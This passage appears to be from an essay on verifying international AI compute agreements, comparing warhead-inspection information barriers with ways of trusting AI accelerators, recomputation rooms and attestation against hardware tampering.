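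The designers of the commercial-parts system argued instead that widely used products have already been thoroughly tested, and that a saboteur would find it hard to tamper with parts that buyers chose at random from ordinary suppliers. Buying this way made construction easier but authentication harder, because commercial products have extra functions and seldom have open designs. The same would be true of AI servers. Buying anonymously from several dealers would protect a Chinese inspector against a server altered to target her, but not against a back door in every chip of that model.

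Joint assembly can help both sides trust circuit boards. American and Chinese engineers could order parts separately, pick from each other's boxes and build the taps at the same table. If both sides knew what every part should look like, neither could change a board without the other noticing. They could not do the same with a chip, because its features are too small to see and making it takes a factory.

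Testing with substitutes works better for AI than for warheads, because a freely available model resembles a secret one much more closely than a harmless radioactive source resembles a bomb. But these tests can still miss problems. The British–Norwegian instrument needed changes after measuring real plutonium, and a meter that works with a public model may also need changes to work with a company's newest one.

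### An accelerator is too complex to inspect

These methods fail most clearly when the device that both sides must trust contains an accelerator. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors. An Intel 80386, the type of processor that White says earlier information barriers used, has about 275,000, and the commercial-parts system replaced it with an even simpler 8-bit controller for the final step. An examiner checking one transistor a second without a break would need about three days for the 80386 and more than 2,500 years for the H100. Machines can work much faster, but examining the inner layers destroys the chip, and some alterations leave almost nothing to see.

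In a warhead inspection, a simple instrument measures a complicated secret object inside a container. A tap or power meter on a working server is likewise a simple instrument that measures a complicated device, so the server's accelerator can remain untrusted. Recomputation and AI inspectors require trusted accelerators, because the instrument itself needs them to run a model.

The commercial-parts system suggests a partial solution. It used an ordinary Windows computer for the difficult analysis and the small controller to produce the final answer. The designers of a recomputation room could let accelerators do the recomputation and connect them to the outside only through a simple controller that passes "match" or "no match". The host could then certify the controller and the room's shielding without understanding every transistor in the accelerators. The host would still have to prevent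 leaks through the timing of the answers.

The controller would not help the inspector, because she needs to know that the answer is true. She could test the accelerators on jobs with known answers, but a saboteur could make a chip give false answers only when its input contained a secret 64-bit pattern. A billion random tests, each with one chance to match the pattern, would have about one chance in 18 billion of finding it. A dishonest host that knew the pattern could include it in a false record.

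The better remedy is to run some of the same jobs on unrelated hardware, such as ordinary processors that imitate the accelerator's rounding. A saboteur would then have to alter both kinds of chip in the same way. This makes recomputation slower, but nobody has to inspect an accelerator. Attestation has no equivalent remedy, because only the suspect chip can sign its report.
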